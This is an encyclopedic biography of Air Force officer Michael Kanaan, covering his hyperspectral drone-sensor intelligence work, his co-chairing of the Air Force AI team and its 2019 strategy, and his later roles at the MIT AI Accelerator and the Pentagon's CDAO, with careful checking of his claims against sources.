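# Michael Kanaan: Air Force intelligence officer and Pentagon AI official

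## Education and early work as an intelligence officer

Michael Kanaan graduated from the US Air Force Academy, worked as an intelligence officer, and became the first chairperson for artificial intelligence (AI) at Air Force headquarters in the Pentagon. He wrote the popular book *T-Minus AI* (2020), and later helped run the Air Force's AI partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and served in the Defense Department's central AI office. Before his AI posts, he spent about five years working on drone sensors and on intelligence about possible targets. Much of the information about those years comes from Kanaan himself or from short biographies used to introduce him to audiences, but Air Force documents contain enough detail to check the main claims.

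Kanaan graduated from Seaholm High School in Birmingham, Michigan, in 2007, according to a local magazine profile, Downtown Publications' *Michael Kanaan* (2024). He was an all-state football player there and remained an athlete at the Air Force Academy, the four-year college in Colorado that trains Air Force officers. The graduation-day newspaper of the U.S. Air Force Academy (2011) lists "Michael James Kanaan" under Squadron 17, among the 1,021 graduates of 25 May 2011. Graduates became second lieutenants, the lowest officer rank, that same day. A little over half of the class was headed for flying jobs, while Kanaan went into intelligence.

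An intelligence officer is a commissioned officer who directs the collection and analysis of information about adversaries for commanders. The officer works out what a commander needs to know, which aircraft or other source could find it out, what the results mean, and how far to trust them. A junior officer may start with a small team of analysts and later move to larger staffs. *Michael W. Johanek*, an official U.S. Air Force biography, describes a career intelligence officer who served at levels from a squadron to a combatant command, the kind of headquarters that runs a war.

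### ACES HY

Kanaan's first post was at the National Air and Space Intelligence Center (NASIC) at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, Ohio. DVIDS's *SecAF presents Harold Brown Award to NASIC researcher* (2026) describes the center's work as "foundational intelligence on global threats". At NASIC, Kanaan worked on ACES HY (Airborne Cueing and Exploitation System Hyperspectral), a 100-pound sensor for the MQ-1 Predator drone. The sensor was very new. Stevenson's report from the Paris Air Show, *PAS 2011* (2011), says Raytheon began producing the first nine units in June 2011, which was a month after Kanaan graduated.

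A hyperspectral sensor is a camera that records light in hundreds of narrow color bands, so that analysts can tell materials apart by how they reflect it. Two substances can match in the three bands of an ordinary color camera but differ in others, because the chemical bonds in each absorb light at particular wavelengths, many of them in the infrared and invisible to the eye. The sensor may therefore distinguish green netting from green leaves that look identical to a pilot. According to promotional text about Raytheon's sensors in sUAS News' *Detecting the Undetectable* (2011), they can also detect disturbed earth, a possible sign of a buried bomb.

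In rough outline, the sensor looks for explosives by measuring how much sunlight a patch of ground, such as a yard where bomb ingredients are drying, reflects in each band. It does this for every pixel, producing a curve called a spectrum. Software corrects the curve for the effects of sun and air, then compares it with laboratory curves for known substances. If the match is close, the crew can turn the Predator's video camera on the spot, which is the "cueing" in the name. The method needs daylight and can't see inside a closed building. It can detect material in the open, or the plumes and aerosols that escape from a bomb workshop, which C4ISR & Networks' *Elite 6 for GEOINT goes to UAV-based explosives detector* (2015) lists among the things the sensor suited.

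The heap is often smaller than a pixel, which makes the explosive ingredient harder to identify. Suppose the soil reflects 40 percent of the light in some band, the ingredient reflects 20 percent, and the ingredient covers a tenth of the pixel. The sensor then records 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38 percent. Damp ground could also cause that two-point dip, and only a pattern of small dips across many bands identifies the substance. *Honoring the contributions of the ACES HY sensor* (Brown, 2019), an official Air Force account of the program, lists this "sub-pixel spectral analysis" among the skills "often reserved for graduate students" that the program's airmen had to learn.

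The quantity of data was another problem. A color image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels holds 3 million values, one per pixel for each of three bands. An image of the same size with 200 bands holds 200 million. At two bytes per value, the files are 6 and 400 megabytes. Over a satellite link of 10 megabits a second (a round figure, for illustration), the smaller file takes about five seconds to send and the larger more than five minutes. Kanaan described the problem in 12 Geniuses' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence with Michael Kanaan*, a podcast episode recorded at the end of 2020. He said that a "massive data cube" had to go by satellite to the United States for processing while the aircraft was still in the air, and that the people who needed the answer might be in a convoy minutes away from a bomb. Defense One's *Hyperspectral sensor lets drones see through camouflage, spot explosives* (2014)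 also warned of "unwieldy data requirements". The Air Force had by then chosen a Los Angeles company to upgrade the sensor's processing, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force chooses Space Computer for advanced persistent-surveillance sensor processing* (2012).

Faster computers solve only part of this problem. If the software wrongly flags one pixel in 10,000, a million-pixel image produces 100 false alarms, which an analyst has to rule out before anyone halts a convoy. The sensor could collect data much faster than a small team could check it.

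### Where it flew, and the 37 tons

Kanaan told 12 Geniuses that the mission flew in "the Middle East", but Downtown Publications reported that he managed a drone program in Afghanistan. Brown's dates strongly suggest Afghanistan. ACES HY debuted at an intelligence ground station at Langley Air Force Base, Virginia, in August 2013, supporting operations against the Taliban, and shifted to Iraq in 2015. Aviation Week's *USAF Turns To Hyperspectral Sensors In Afghanistan* also describes the use of such sensors to search for Taliban bomb factories. Some of the processing was done in the Middle East, however. C4ISR & Networks reported that NASIC's analysts handed the near-real-time processing to two air intelligence units in Kuwait in 2014.

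The date of the first missions is uncertain. Kanaan recalled arriving "mere months" before them, and Aviation Week's *USAF’s Hyperspectral Sensor—ACES HY—Is Set To Deploy Soon* gave early 2012 as the planned deployment date. Brown's date of August 2013 is for the debut at Langley, so there may have been earlier flights under NASIC, or the schedule may have slipped.

Kanaan said about 16 people on the mission flew the aircraft, moved the camera and did the analysis, though his wording leaves it unclear how many of them were overseas. By his account, they took 37 tonnes of "already weaponized, explosive material off the battlefield" and were recognized for saving 2,500 lives.

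The figure of 37 tons is sound, but it needs a different description. In May 2015 C4ISR & Networks credited ACES HY with finding "an assessed 37 tons of illicit material for targeting considerations". "Assessed" means that the weight was an analysts' estimate. "Illicit material" is a wider category than weaponized explosives, and Brown's examples of it include oil stills. Analysts had put the material forward for targeting, which doesn't mean that anyone had removed it, although airmen in Brown's account remember watching finds being blown up within 24 hours. The amount is certainly believable, since Brown gives over 200,000 pounds (100 US tons) for the first two years and 600,000 pounds for Iraq and Afghanistan together by December 2018, when the sensor was retired along with the Predator.

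Kanaan didn't say who had given the recognition or how they had counted the 2,500 lives. C4ISR & Networks gives no number, and Brown writes only of "countless lives saved". Any such figure depends on guesses about how many bombs the material would have made and how many of those would have killed someone, so it is best to treat this one as Kanaan's claim.

A podcast biography, Lystn's *The Language of AI with Michael Kanaan*, calls him the officer in charge of a "$75 million hyperspectral mission". Defense One gave a price of up to $6 million per sensor, so the nine sensors would cost up to $54 million, not counting aircraft time or analysts. That makes $75 million about the right size, but Lystn doesn't specify what the sum covers. "Officer in charge" is probably a better description than Kanaan's "commanding a new mission", because command in the Air Force is a formal legal authority that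 a new lieutenant running a team would not normally hold.

### Machine learning and the ImageNet date

Kanaan said that the ACES HY team got its results "even without" AI, and that he was drawn to AI by the thought of how much sooner it might have warned someone.

The AI he had in mind is machine learning, which means building software that finds patterns in example data instead of following hand-written rules. A hand-written rule for ACES HY might flag every pixel whose brightness dips by a certain amount at certain wavelengths, and a programmer would then have to add exceptions for dust, shadow and each kind of soil. With machine learning, people supply thousands of pixels already labeled as explosive, soil or crops. The program predicts a label for each one, measures its error, adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. Its makers then test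 it on new pixels. People still choose the examples, the labels and the measure of error, so Kanaan went too far when he told 12 Geniuses that such programs make predictions "without any overall guidance from us". The choice of examples affects how well a program works, and one trained on examples from only one Afghan province may do badly in Iraq.

He dates his interest to 2011 and to ImageNet, a large database of labeled photographs used to test image recognition. He said in the podcast that ImageNet reached a milestone that year roughly level with human performance. The Downtown Publications profile makes a stronger claim, that ImageNet was the first time a machine could identify an image better than a person, and mentions it alongside IBM's Watson. The date is right for Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011.

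The ImageNet date is wrong. In the best-known version of the yearly ImageNet contest, a program made five guesses at what a photograph showed, out of 1,000 categories, and scored an error if none was correct. The 2011 winner failed on about 26 percent of the images, far worse than a person would. The breakthrough came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network (a machine-learning program with many layers of simple adjustable units). Its error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The usual human benchmark is about 5.1 percent, based largely on one trained volunteer. Programs got below that in early 2015, when researchers at Microsoft reported 4.94 percent.

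Kanaan has conflated two events three years apart and dated both before either had happened. This does little harm to his story, and if anything the real date suits it better. By the autumn of 2012 he was no longer a cadet or a brand-new lieutenant, and he had, or was about to have, more images from ACES HY than anyone could get through quickly enough.

### Target development against ISIS

By May 2015 Kanaan was a first lieutenant and assistant director of operations in NASIC's GEOINT Analysis Squadron, which had 417 members, according to Lystn. GEOINT, or geospatial intelligence, is drawn from imagery and location data. An assistant director of operations helps manage a squadron's daily work but does not command it. While in this post, he accepted the C4ISR & Networks award given to the ACES HY program as a whole. In his remarks he spoke of having turned "what is essentially an R&D function"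 into intelligence that troops could use.

He then moved to Operation Inherent Resolve, the US-led military campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria, which had begun in 2014. Downtown Publications gives the years as 2015 and 2016 and quotes him as "heading up target development", the intelligence work of identifying and documenting possible military targets before anyone decides whether to strike them. An analyst establishes what a building is for, who uses it, exactly where it stands and what civilian life surrounds it. Other intelligence staff check the file, and planners and lawyers ask whether an attack would be lawful and would serve the campaign. A commander with the authority to order a strike makes the decision, and many files never lead to one.

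Still, a strike can follow the analysis very closely. In Brown's account of ACES HY, one officer describes a find of 1,000 pounds of illicit material that was rubble 45 minutes later, and another airman recalls a night over Iraq when a strike destroyed a production facility and killed "a high value individual". Kanaan tends to present the sensor as a means of warning friendly troops, which it was, but it also provided intelligence for strikes. Analysts bear some responsibility for what follows from their work, even if someone else gives the order.

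Kanaan's exact role is harder to establish because his title changes from one biography to the next. He told 12 Geniuses that he was "Director of Target Development". Lystn describes him as the information technology lead for an 1,800-member enterprise, and a speaker biography from Government Executive says he led "a National Intelligence Campaign". The most official description is in *68th Annual Arthur S. Flemming Award winners announced* (Pons, 2017), an Air Force news release about a prize for federal employees. It describes Kanaan, by then a captain, as "analytic lead to more than 1,800 analysts" for the general in charge of the coalition's air forces. The release also credits him with a "federated model of analysis", a way of sharing the work among units in different places. A captain would not ordinarily command 1,800 people, so he probably coordinated the analysts' work while their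 own commanders stayed in charge of them.

Pons gives more concrete results. Kanaan's team built a common intelligence picture, a shared display that gave analysts millions of previously unsearchable data points from surveillance drones, along with open-source information. Analysts went from 170 daily research actions to 25 and from 24 research programs to three, and the hours they spent each day on target development shrank to minutes. These figures come from a prize citation, with no account of how they were measured, and a shorter process isn't necessarily more accurate. The problem, as with ACES HY, was too much data for the people who had to read it. Pons lists shared data, cloud computing and fewer steps as the remedies, but doesn't mention machine learning. AI became Kanaan's job only in his next assignment, at the Pentagon, on the staff of the Air Force's director of intelligence.

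## Leading AI strategy at Air Force headquarters

Kanaan had two AI jobs at the Pentagon, which biographies tend to merge. In the first, he was "enterprise lead" for AI and machine learning on the staff of the deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the general who oversees Air Force intelligence from headquarters. In Pentagon usage, an enterprise is a whole organization rather than one unit. The second job covered the entire Air Force. In November 2018 he became one of three co-chairs of a new AI team, with members from across the headquarters and the Air Force Research Laboratory. He kept the intelligence post at first, since Inside Defense gave it as his title when he announced the team on 4 December.

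His superior in intelligence, Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, was already looking for this kind of software. Defense Daily's *Air Force Needs 'Disruptive' AI, Data Processing Technologies* describes her plan to have industry supply machine learning to handle the growing flow of data from drones, satellites and public sources, a much larger version of the ACES HY problem.

Kanaan's start date at the Pentagon is uncertain by about a year. AI Magazine's *Michael Kanaan* says he spent four years there as co-chair before joining the MIT partnership, which began in January 2020. That would put his arrival in about 2016. But Pons still placed him in a "director's action group" at Wright-Patterson in May 2017, though that award notice may simply name the unit that nominated him. He can't have been co-chair for four years, because the team didn't exist until November 2018. SXSW's *Michael Kanaan*,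 a speaker page for the 2020 festival, still lists him as co-chair. If he left early that year, he held the title for well under two years.

### Chairperson or co-chair

Biographies often call Kanaan the Air Force's first chairperson for AI, but reports from the time call him a co-chair. Pomerleau (2018), who covered the December announcement, describes a 22-member team led by Kanaan, the service's deputy chief technology officer Leslie Perkins, and an unnamed member of the staff for multidomain command and control, which works on directing air, space and cyber forces together. A photograph caption in Air Education and Training Command's *Future of the Air Force and Goodfellow* (2019) calls him "Air Force co-chair for artificial intelligence", and his publisher, BenBella Books, also uses "co-chair". The team was new, so "first" is fair, but he was one of its first three chairs.

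The team was a committee with members from legal, personnel, logistics, intelligence and other offices. Its first task was to write the Air Force's AI strategy, and it was also meant to help the service's capability development council get AI products to airmen. SXSW's page lists Kanaan's responsibilities as "authoring" strategies, "guiding" integration plans and "synchronizing" efforts, but does not mention approving or funding anything. The festival says participants supply this text.

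General David Goldfein, the chief of staff, and Matt Donovan, the acting secretary, signed the strategy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Strategy Provides Pathway for AI Rollout*. The strategy divides the work into five focus areas and names the offices responsible for each. It mentions Kanaan's team once, which was to lead public discussion of AI ethics with the research laboratory. Other offices were responsible for computers, data, purchasing and personnel. Kanaan could draft, persuade and coordinate, but he needed the agreement of the people who controlled budgets.

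Kanaan, then a captain, had a receptive audience among officers well above his rank. General Stephen Wilson, seven grades above him as vice chief of staff and the service's second-ranking officer, was an AI enthusiast. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported Wilson's prediction that "every airman" would have a device like Amazon's Alexa to sift data and help with decisions. The citation for an innovation award that Kanaan won in 2018 credits him with shaping "the highest levels of operations, messaging and funding". Military citations are customarily generous, and this one does not identify any decision he changed or record how often Wilson or any other general took his advice.

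### Project Maven and the joint center

Two better-known AI organizations of those years belonged to the Defense Department as a whole. One, Project Maven, applied AI to the images and other data that surveillance aircraft collect. Pomerleau calls it the Air Force's signature AI program, but Shanahan, an Air Force lieutenant general, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2019 that he had run it in the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence. The mistake is easy to make because Maven's formal name was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, and Kanaan's group was also a "cross-functional team". Kanaan told his audience that Maven had taken nearly four months to hold its first meeting and his own team less than 30 days.

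The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) had the wider job of getting AI into use across all the services. The department set it up in June 2018, and it had a staff of 30 that December, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's AI Transformation Takes Off*. Shanahan moved from Maven to become its director the same month, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Lieutenant General John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan*. The Air Force strategy was formally an annex to the department's AI strategy, which JAIC carried out.

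In *Fly-Fight-AI*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Lindsey Sheppard explained why each service might need its own AI strategy as well. She argued that each has particular interests and must find its own budget and talent. By September 2019, the Army had an AI task force, partly at Carnegie Mellon University, while the Navy had published no direction on AI.

### The five principles and the 2019 strategy

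On 26 June 2019, at a conference in Washington, Kanaan set out five principles that had guided the Air Force while it prepared to declassify its AI strategy. C4ISRNET's *The Air Force's 5 principles to advance artificial intelligence* (2019) reported them in full. Kanaan's team had the job of writing the strategy, which the service published on 12 September as the U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Annex to The Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019). Its five focus areas follow the principles in the same order and largely the same words. The principles had changed more between his first list, in December 2018, and the June speech.

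| Kanaan's list, December 2018 | Focus area in the 2019 strategy | Offices responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud and software services | 1. Drive down technological barriers to entry | Chief information officer; acquisition |
| Training-quality data; authoritative data (two items) | 2. Treat data as a strategic asset | Chief data officer |
| Free algorithms | 3. Democratize access to AI | Chief information officer; acquisition; research laboratory |
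| A skilled workforce | 4. Recruit, develop and "upskill" the workforce | Personnel |
| No equivalent | 5. Increase transparency and cooperation | AI team; research laboratory |

The government created many of the technological barriers itself. Kanaan complained that companies had to build special, more expensive versions of their products for government systems when the ordinary commercial version would often do. "Unclassified does not mean un-secured," he said. The strategy therefore favors renting finished programs, tools for building programs, or computing power and storage over a network. Sheppard thought this didn't go far enough, because the strategy made no explicit commitment to replace old computers and networks, and the Pentagon's big cloud contract, JEDI, was stalled. Shanahan had a similar worry. At another 2019 event where Kanaan spoke, Shanahan described trying to "bolt" advanced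 AI onto old systems, according to GovLoop's *Key Official Shares Air Force's 5 AI Priorities*. The criticism seems right, because a rented program is of little use on a base whose network can't reach it.

Kanaan adapted the puzzle about a tree falling in a forest to explain the importance of data. He said that what matters now is whether something was there to measure it. If mechanics record a repair only on paper, no program can learn from it. If they type it in, but one squadron writes "hydraulic leak" and another "fluid loss", someone has to reconcile the two before the records are useful as training examples. The strategy therefore calls for common standards, official sources of data, searchable stores and stronger government rights to data. It also warns that adversaries will try to deceive the software, which C4ISRNET's account of the speech doesn't mention.

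On access, Kanaan's speech emphasized who would use AI, and he wanted the service to think about 99 percent of its workforce rather than the top one percent. The strategy is mostly about where the algorithms come from. It directs the Air Force to use free, publicly available algorithms, share its own internally, and record where outputs came from. Sheppard singled out this openness to public code as a break with the past, since defense officials had often assumed that secret, single-supplier software was safer. The strategy acknowledges that adversaries can use the same algorithms.

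Kanaan asked for a new national defense education act, a reference to the 1958 law that put federal money into science teaching after Sputnik. He said the United States had 50,000 qualified graduates a year for 500,000 technology jobs. That ratio is less alarming than it looks because it compares one year's graduates with all the jobs open at a given moment, according to MeriTalk's report of a talk he gave that December. People who already work in the field or who trained in something else fill many of those jobs. Still, his emphasis on education matches the strategy, which calls skills and the "cultural adoption" of new technology the Air Force's biggest challenge.

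Transparency was the late addition. Kanaan argued that Americans should discuss the ethics of AI openly, partly as a signal to other countries, and because AI "bolsters our biases". In the strategy, the Air Force promises to share work with allies, companies and universities and to talk about the legal and moral questions. However, it kept a separate appendix on which AI projects should come first under a more restrictive marking. Sheppard praised the public document for creating a means of holding people to account, and it does name an office for every task. But it has no deadlines, sums of money or numerical targets, so an outsider would struggle to say whether any of those offices had succeeded.

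### Computer languages as foreign languages

The most original idea attributed to Kanaan is that the armed forces should treat programming languages as they treat foreign languages. The military tests recruits for their aptitude for foreign languages, records who speaks what, assigns people accordingly and pays some of them extra. Kanaan told Breese in *Open Code*, an article for the Air Force's magazine, that Python, Java and C++ also have vocabularies and grammars, and that the same kinds of aptitude tests could find people suited to learning them.

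Kanaan was trying to help the Air Force find out which of its people could program. A personnel system that classifies people by occupation doesn't show that a dentist writes software at home. Government Executive (2018) reported that Chief Master Sergeant Mark Allen, the senior enlisted adviser for Air Force intelligence, raised the same problem in August 2018, asking when the service would give airmen credit for expertise they already had.

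Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Looking for Airmen Who Speak Computer* describes the original plan for a pilot program within the Language Enabled Airman Program, which already existed for foreign languages. Organizers would identify airmen who could code, then look for missions that needed them, such as work on personnel databases. After six to eight months, the Air Force would consider creating permanent positions.

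The service adopted part of this. It built an online self-assessment, and the 2019 strategy endorsed a "Computer Language Initiative" in nearly the same words Kanaan used in his speeches, describing the two kinds of language as "functional and objective equivalents". By December 2019, he said, more than 3,000 people had come forward, "from dentists to pilots" in MeriTalk's summary. That is under one percent of the 450,000 people he counted in the Air Force, though it includes only those who completed the self-assessment and rated themselves as knowledgeable. Dupree's *Computer Language Self-Assessment gives Reserve Citizen Airmen unique opportunities* describes how a reservist could then get a temporary assignment, for instance with the Chief Data Office, on a project such as predicting when aircraft need maintenance.

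Kanaan had cited the department's rewards for foreign languages as a model, but Dupree mentions no bonus for coders. The Air Force's Personnel Center describes a later version of the language bonus, which depends on scores for listening, reading and speaking and goes only to members of specified language communities. Python doesn't seem to fit those criteria. The effort to treat coding like a foreign language seems to have included finding coders and lending them out, but not paying them a monthly bonus.

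The comparison between programming and foreign languages is also open to doubt. Foreign-language speakers take a standard test, whereas the coders graded themselves. Knowing a programming language is a smaller part of a programmer's job than knowing Arabic is of an interpreter's. Someone can write correct Python and still train a useless model, because the hard parts are the statistics and choosing the data. A programmer also needs a computer on which the Air Force allows unapproved code to run, while an interpreter needs only someone to talk to. The analogy was a good way to explain to personnel officers why they should count a neglected skill, but it was less useful for deciding what they should do next.

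### Honors

Kanaan won his most substantial award, the Arthur S. Flemming Award, for intelligence work before he held his AI posts. The award goes to federal employees with three to 15 years of service who are nominated by their agencies. The Downtown Jaycees, a civic group, founded it in 1948, and a commission and George Washington University's school of public policy present it. Kanaan was one of ten winners at the 68th awards in 2017, in the Leadership and Management category. George Washington University's *Protecting You from Landslides, Mosquito-borne Viruses and Nuclear Waste* (2017) cites the intelligence picture that his team built from drone data. It reports that daily target development fell from an hour and a half to five minutes, which is more exact than the Air Force's release. It also calls him the Air Force's "mission manager" for a national campaign against the Islamic State,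 which is probably the origin of the later claim that he "led" one. More than 600 other people have won the award, including Neil Armstrong, Robert Gates and Elizabeth Dole, whom BenBella Books mentions.

The Air Force created the General Larry O. Spencer Innovation Award in 2015, with one prize for an individual and one for a team, and named it after a former vice chief of staff who had campaigned to cut costs. Kanaan received the individual award on 17 September 2018 from Goldfein, Secretary of the Air Force Heather Wilson and Chief Master Sergeant of the Air Force Kaleth Wright, according to Taylor, in *Airmen receive Gen. Larry O. Spencer Innovation Award during AFA ceremony*. The 2018 award covered work done between April 2017 and March 2018, before he became co-chair. *AF Innovation Award Recipients Announced*, a notice about the 2016 prizes, says the award is for innovation that saves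 money and manpower. Taylor's account of Kanaan's award doesn't mention savings and praises him as a "thought leader in the digital field".

Forbes magazine put him on its "30 Under 30" list for 2019, which named 30 people in each of 20 categories. Philadelphia Magazine's *Meet the Philadelphians on Forbes 30 Under 30 List for 2019* reports that Forbes chose the 600 from nearly 15,000 online submissions, or about one in 25. The Fast Company Impact Council, which sometimes appears among his honors, is a business magazine's membership group, not a prize, and BenBella's list of his honors omits it.

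### The posts that came after

The AI team continued without Kanaan. Joseph Chapa led it from July 2021 and then became the Air Force's chief officer for responsible AI (Leishman, 2022, *Joseph Chapa Promoted to Chief Responsible AI Ethics Officer at Air Force*). The Department of the Air Force, which also includes the Space Force, now has a permanent Chief Data and AI Office that does the central AI work. That office controls the new AI strategy, which the department cleared for publication in April 2026 (Department of the Air Force, 2026).

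Air Force intelligence has its own chief AI officer, Colonel Daniel May, whose job is the closest current equivalent to Kanaan's first one. A colonel is three grades above a captain. In *USAF Leader Shares 4 Hot AI Business Opportunities for 2026* (Host, 2026), May asks for paid, unrestricted access to large language models, because the free access that airmen have now is running up a large bill and slowing down under heavy use. He wants software that can move a new model onto classified networks at the push of a button instead of over four months. He would also like AI agents to help decide which information the United States may share with foreign governments, which requires looking up a lot of old policy. The 2019 strategy told the service to digitize its everyday work. May improves on that advice by saying that organizations often digitize a paper process without changing any of its steps,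 and so keep its weaknesses.

Sweeney (2025), an Air Force officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* that the service still gives people such jobs for too short a time. He wants a general to lead AI adoption for six to ten years. He cites a member of a disbanded military command, who estimated that a newcomer to a two-year post takes a year to learn the job and is a lame duck after eighteen months, which leaves six useful months. A four-year post would leave two and a half years. By that estimate, Kanaan had only a few useful months as co-chair, though his earlier work in intelligence must have shortened the learning. The historical cases in the study include Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear reactor program for 33 years. Nearly all of them are successes, and Sweeney doesn't examine leaders who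 stayed as long and achieved little.

Kanaan hoped that airmen in every occupation would write code for their own problems. Sweeney instead proposes a separate career field of AI engineers. The Air Force would post them to ordinary units, where they would start with dull jobs such as scheduling and fuel planning. He wants salaries and bonuses high enough to keep them in uniform.

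## MIT, the Defense Department's AI office, Harvard and his present work

In 2020 Kanaan became director of operations at the Air Force's AI partnership with MIT. The month is uncertain because the SXSW page that still called him co-chair may have been out of date by the festival. AI Magazine (2020) gave his new title in its December issue, when he was still a captain.

### The AI Accelerator

The partnership's full name is the Department of the Air Force–MIT Artificial Intelligence Accelerator. Its partners are the department, MIT's campus in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center that the university runs for the government. They work under a cooperative agreement, which gives the federal agency a substantial part in the work it pays for, whereas an ordinary grant mostly leaves the work to the recipient. The Air Force sends officers and enlisted airmen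 to MIT to join professors, researchers and students on the project teams, according to the accelerator. The accelerator began with ten three-year projects, divided into 15 lines of research, and now has more than 20 projects.

Downtown Publications says Kanaan "established" the partnership while he was at the Pentagon. He may well have helped, since he was co-chair when MIT and the Air Force announced their agreement in May 2019, but such an agreement needs the approval of people far senior to a captain. Kanaan described his role more modestly, telling 12 Geniuses that he was "standing up" the partnership, military slang for getting a new organization running. That fits the job of a director of operations in the partnership's first year.

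He gave the Accelerator three aims: research projects, AI education for the Air Force's workforce, and work on ethics and safety. The research was meant to serve the public as well as the military. According to AI Magazine, the early projects included software for teaching foreign languages and drones that could fly together on humanitarian missions. Kanaan also spoke of predicting where wildfires would spread and finding people in flooded areas.

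The education work was for people of every rank, most of whom would never build an AI system. One later example was Lead AI, a trial course for commanders, senior sergeants and civilian leaders that began in the autumn of 2022, by which time Kanaan may have left. More than 1,400 people applied and the Accelerator took 200, according to MilitarySpot's *Air Force and MIT Tackle AI Accelerator Challenge* (2022). The applications show demand among leaders, but they don't measure whether the course changed how any of them bought or used software.

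The third aim, which Kanaan described as leading "the dialogue" on ethics and safety, is harder to assess because a dialogue has no obvious end. He also wanted to revive the cooperation between government, universities and industry that he credited with bringing the internet into people's homes. However, none of the Accelerator's three founding partners came from industry.

Kanaan was the Accelerator's director of operations, not its head. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator lists two directors, currently Professor Daniela Rus for MIT and Colonel Mark Weems for the Air Force. In Air Force units, a director of operations usually runs the daily work on behalf of the commander. At MIT that would mean looking after the airmen, keeping projects in touch with the units that might use the results, and explaining the work to outsiders, which Kanaan did often. DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *AIA Team* lists several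 other majors as "project liaisons", who connect the Air Force with particular research teams.

The MIT researchers design the algorithms, run the experiments and publish the results. Officers mostly contribute knowledge of the job the software is supposed to do. Robinson (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Accelerator*, gives the example of Major Josh Rountree, a test pilot who was director of operations by February 2024 and used his flying experience to inform a project on safe autonomy. Kanaan could offer something similar from ACES HY, where he had seen what happens when a sensor collects more than its analysts can read. He held a military post at MIT, not a faculty one, so it would be a mistake to describe him as an MIT AI researcher.

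### A weather radar where there is no radar

Kanaan described one project to 12 Geniuses. The Air Force needs to know about storms in places that have no weather station or where one would be too hard to maintain, and he asked how AI could "simulate the existence of a ground weather station". He didn't name the project, but the description fits Global Synthetic Weather Radar (GSWR), which Lincoln Laboratory was developing at the time.

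A real weather radar sends out radio pulses and measures how much of each pulse rain, hail or snow reflects back. It covers only a few hundred kilometers, so oceans and many poorer countries have little or no coverage. Weather satellites cover far more of the Earth, but their ordinary cameras show the tops of clouds. A thunderstorm and the thin, high cloud spreading away from it can look equally cold in an infrared picture, although only the storm is likely to damage an aircraft.

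GSWR combines several imperfect inputs: infrared and visible satellite images, lightning detections and the output of a conventional weather model, which calculates the state of the atmosphere from the laws of physics. Lightning, for instance, helps distinguish a storm from the harmless cloud beside it. The software is a convolutional neural network, a machine-learning program that finds patterns in images by passing many small filters over them.

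To train the network, the developers needed examples with the right answer attached. *Synthetic Weather Radar* (Veillette and Iskenderian, 2020) describes using radar measurements from a satellite in a joint mission of NASA and Japan's space agency. The satellite's radar covers only a narrow strip beneath its path and returns too seldom to follow a storm, but each pass over a storm supplies a measurement to learn from. The network learns from many such examples to estimate a storm's intensity and height from the other data alone, and it can then produce radar-like images of areas without radar coverage.

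To make forecasts, the software tracks how storms are moving and projects them along the same path. This works well for an hour or so, but after 12 hours most thunderstorms have died and others have formed elsewhere. GSWR therefore blends the short-range projection with the conventional weather model to produce forecasts up to 12 hours ahead, according to R&D World's *Global Synthetic Weather Radar*.

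Kanaan's examples, the North Pole and Antarctica, were unlucky choices. Stations are hard to maintain there, but the satellites that monitor one region continuously sit above the equator and view the poles at a very low angle or not at all. A system that depends on their images therefore has the least data at the poles and should be much more useful over a tropical ocean.

He also called it "one of the projects we work on", which is only loosely true. Hopper, writing for the Air Force's 557th Weather Wing, traces the idea to the Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted radar-like pictures of the waters just off the American coast. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Air Force leaders then saw a use for it overseas and paid the laboratory to extend it to the rest of the world. The Accelerator has its own weather and climate project, the Earth Intelligence Engine. Kanaan went straight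 from missing weather stations to flood prediction in the same answer, so he may have been describing both projects.

The 557th Weather Wing's *Global Synthetic Weather Radar* describes how Air Force forecasters use their skill in reading satellite pictures to check GSWR's output and help Lincoln Laboratory with "teaching" the machine. This is a sensible way to catch absurd results, but it is a weak test of accuracy because the forecasters rely partly on the same pictures as the network. A better test is to run the system in a region that has ground radar and compare its output with the radar's.

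In January 2021 NextGen Federal Systems, a West Virginia company, announced an Air Force contract to turn the GSWR research into a working service, with part of Raytheon as a partner, according to Intelligence Community News' *NextGen wins GSWR contract*. The service would run on Amazon's cloud for government customers, first for testing and eventually for operations. GSWR won an R&D 100 Award, a prize for new technology, the same year. Harrold (2022) still described it as a product that would help the Air Force plan missions.

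It is unclear whether the system became part of forecasters' daily work. The Air Force has publicized the research, the contract and the testing, but does not seem to have announced that the system entered service. Lincoln Laboratory has since worked on a sharper version for Canadian airspace with NAV CANADA, the company that runs the country's air traffic control. The Accelerator also listed synthetic radar among the promising uses of AI in weather when it advertised a workshop for June 2026 (DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *Earth Intelligence Engine*). Kanaan picked a good example of useful military AI, though other people built it and he explained it to the public.

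### Deputy chief information officer at CDAO

By April 2024 Kanaan, by then a major, had returned to the Pentagon to work in the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Defense Department's central office for data and AI. According to CDAO, the department created it in February 2022 by combining four organizations: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which Shanahan had led; the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists; the office of the chief data officer; and Advana, a system for analyzing the department's own data. CDAO writes data and AI policy for all the services and provides some of the shared software they need, whereas Kanaan's earlier team had coordinated AI only for the Air Force.

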